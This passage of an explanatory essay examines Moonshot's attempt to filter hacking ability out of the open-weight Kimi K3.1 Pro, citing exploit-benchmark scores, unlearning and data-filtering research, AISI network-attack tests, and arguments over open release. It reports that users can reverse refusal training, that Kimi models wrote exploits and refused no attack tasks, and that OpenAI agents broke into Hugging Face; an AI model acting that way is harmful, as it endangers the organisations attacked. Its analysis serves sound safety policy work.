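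The big companies' repairs do protect their customers. If Amazon Web Services fixes a flaw, a clinic that stores its records there becomes safer without joining anything. But nobody at Amazon will check the booking program that the clinic's former technician wrote in 2011.

### How Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

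While developing the model, Moonshot noticed that it was getting steadily better at hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the result on recently discovered flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

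| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it lowered the score by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points gained from the extra training. The "trimmed" model that people can download is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

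Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. The comparison is much more informative than a company's statement that it filtered its data, because it shows how little the filtering achieved.

### Why a good programmer can learn to attack

Much of the skill survived because attacking a program takes most of the same work as repairing it. A programmer who receives a crash report for the program with room for a 100-character name reads the code to find where the name goes, guesses that long names are the problem, and runs the program with a 200-character name to confirm it. The programmer then inspects the memory to see what the extra characters overwrote.

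An attacker goes through the same steps until the last one, where the programmer adds a line that rejects long names and the attacker instead chooses extra characters that overwrite something useful. Removing articles about hacking takes away some well-known tricks for that step. But a model that can read code, run experiments and learn from failure can often work them out again, particularly if it has several attempts.

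This illustrates the warning in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* about models that do "everything but X". Moonshot could probably have reduced the hacking score much further by removing the difficult programming tasks, but then few programmers would have wanted the model.

Filtering seems to work better in biology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could still use the missing facts if somebody put them into the conversation.

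Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported similar success in January 2026 with filtering out medical knowledge, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as models grew larger.

Three differences may explain why Moonshot did not do as well. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specific facts, such as which change to a virus has which effect, and a model cannot easily deduce them from other subjects. Hacking depends more on reasoning. The attacker also usually has the program to examine, and can include much of the missing information in the conversation. Finally, Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which presumably retained whatever security knowledge it had gained in its original training.

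Removing an ability spares users from having to prove their identity, but it limits all of them alike. The clinic's technician loses the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed, just as the intruder does.

### What changes when the weights are open

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban accounts or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Users can also often reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

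Kimi users may not even need to get around its safeguards. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a set of flaws in Google's Chrome browser in July, the safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits, The Decoder reported. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), this test gives a model a known flaw and measures how well it can turn that flaw into a complete exploit. K3 was well behind the best American models.

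Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's simulated company networks. On the first network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

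Neither model completed the hardest network, although two OpenAI models had. No one was defending the networks, so Martin quotes AISI's caution that the tests don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended one.

Moonshot's stated principle, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), is not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AISI's results suggest that Moonshot kept to this, since OpenAI's closed models can do more. But the principle compares Kimi with the best models anywhere, including those that a criminal would have to pass an identity check to use. It would be better to compare Kimi with the models a criminal could already get without safeguards, which it clearly outperformed on AISI's networks.

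Moonshot can answer that DeepSeek's open model scored higher on its own exploit test, so withholding Kimi would not have stopped criminals from getting that ability. DeepSeek could say the same about Kimi. If each company looks only at what the others have released, each can conclude that its own release changes little, while the models available to criminals keep improving.

| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
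|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very wide, for selected organisations | The system, at the user's request | Yes | Partial, by choosing and monitoring the users |
| Claude Fable 5 | Very wide, with some requests passed to a weaker model | The system, at the user's request | Yes | Partial, with mistakes in both directions |
| OpenAI's models under Daybreak | Very wide, and wider for approved users | The system, at the user's request | Yes | Partial, through identity checks and filters |
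| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Very wide | The system, at the user's request | None over copies already made | Slight, because most of the skill survived the removal |

China may restrict such releases. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restricting exports of tools for finding security flaws, according to AsiaOne. The draft appears to target specialised technology, and it is unclear how it would apply to a general model that can do both tasks and that anyone abroad can download.

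### The case for open release

Open weights have advantages for defenders. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send a list of its security flaws to another company. It can train the model further on its own systems, and nobody can withdraw the model or change it without warning. That assurance matters a good deal to organisations outside the United States after the American order on Mythos. The clinic's technician, who might never have qualified for Glasswing, can use Kimi to check the old booking program. Moonshot makes much the same argument about neglected older software.

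Open models are often cheaper as well. AISI compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Low prices help attackers too, but an attacker may need to find only one flaw, while a defender has to check every program.

Researchers benefit from open weights because some experiments require access to a model's parameters. O'Brien and his colleagues needed that access to test whether their filtering resisted further training, and sending requests to someone else's server would not have been enough. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also uses them in some of its safety research.

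Open release also limits the power of the companies that sell closed models. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* expresses suspicion of a few leading developers' claim that open models are dangerous and their own are safe. Those developers have a commercial interest in that claim, and closed weights did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. But AISI, which has no model to sell, agrees that open release permanently removes several important safeguards.

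Shevlane doubts that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume. Anyone who downloads the model can use it, but has no say in how others do. Modern handcuffs, for example, are widely available but have mostly helped the police, because the police have the right to arrest people. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. This would answer some of the objections to leaving the decision with Anthropic or OpenAI, though the order on Mythos shows that governments can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

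Much of the disagreement is about timing. In July AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Restricting a model therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare, and Mythos 5 was about five months old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Moonshot argues that abilities should spread gradually, and such a delay is one way to achieve that.

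Five months is enough for a large software company to repair its main products, but many organisations take longer to install the repairs. The head start also goes mostly to those with access to the restricted models. The clinic benefits when its suppliers fix their software, but it may get its first unrestricted model to use on its own booking program on the same day as the people who want to break in.
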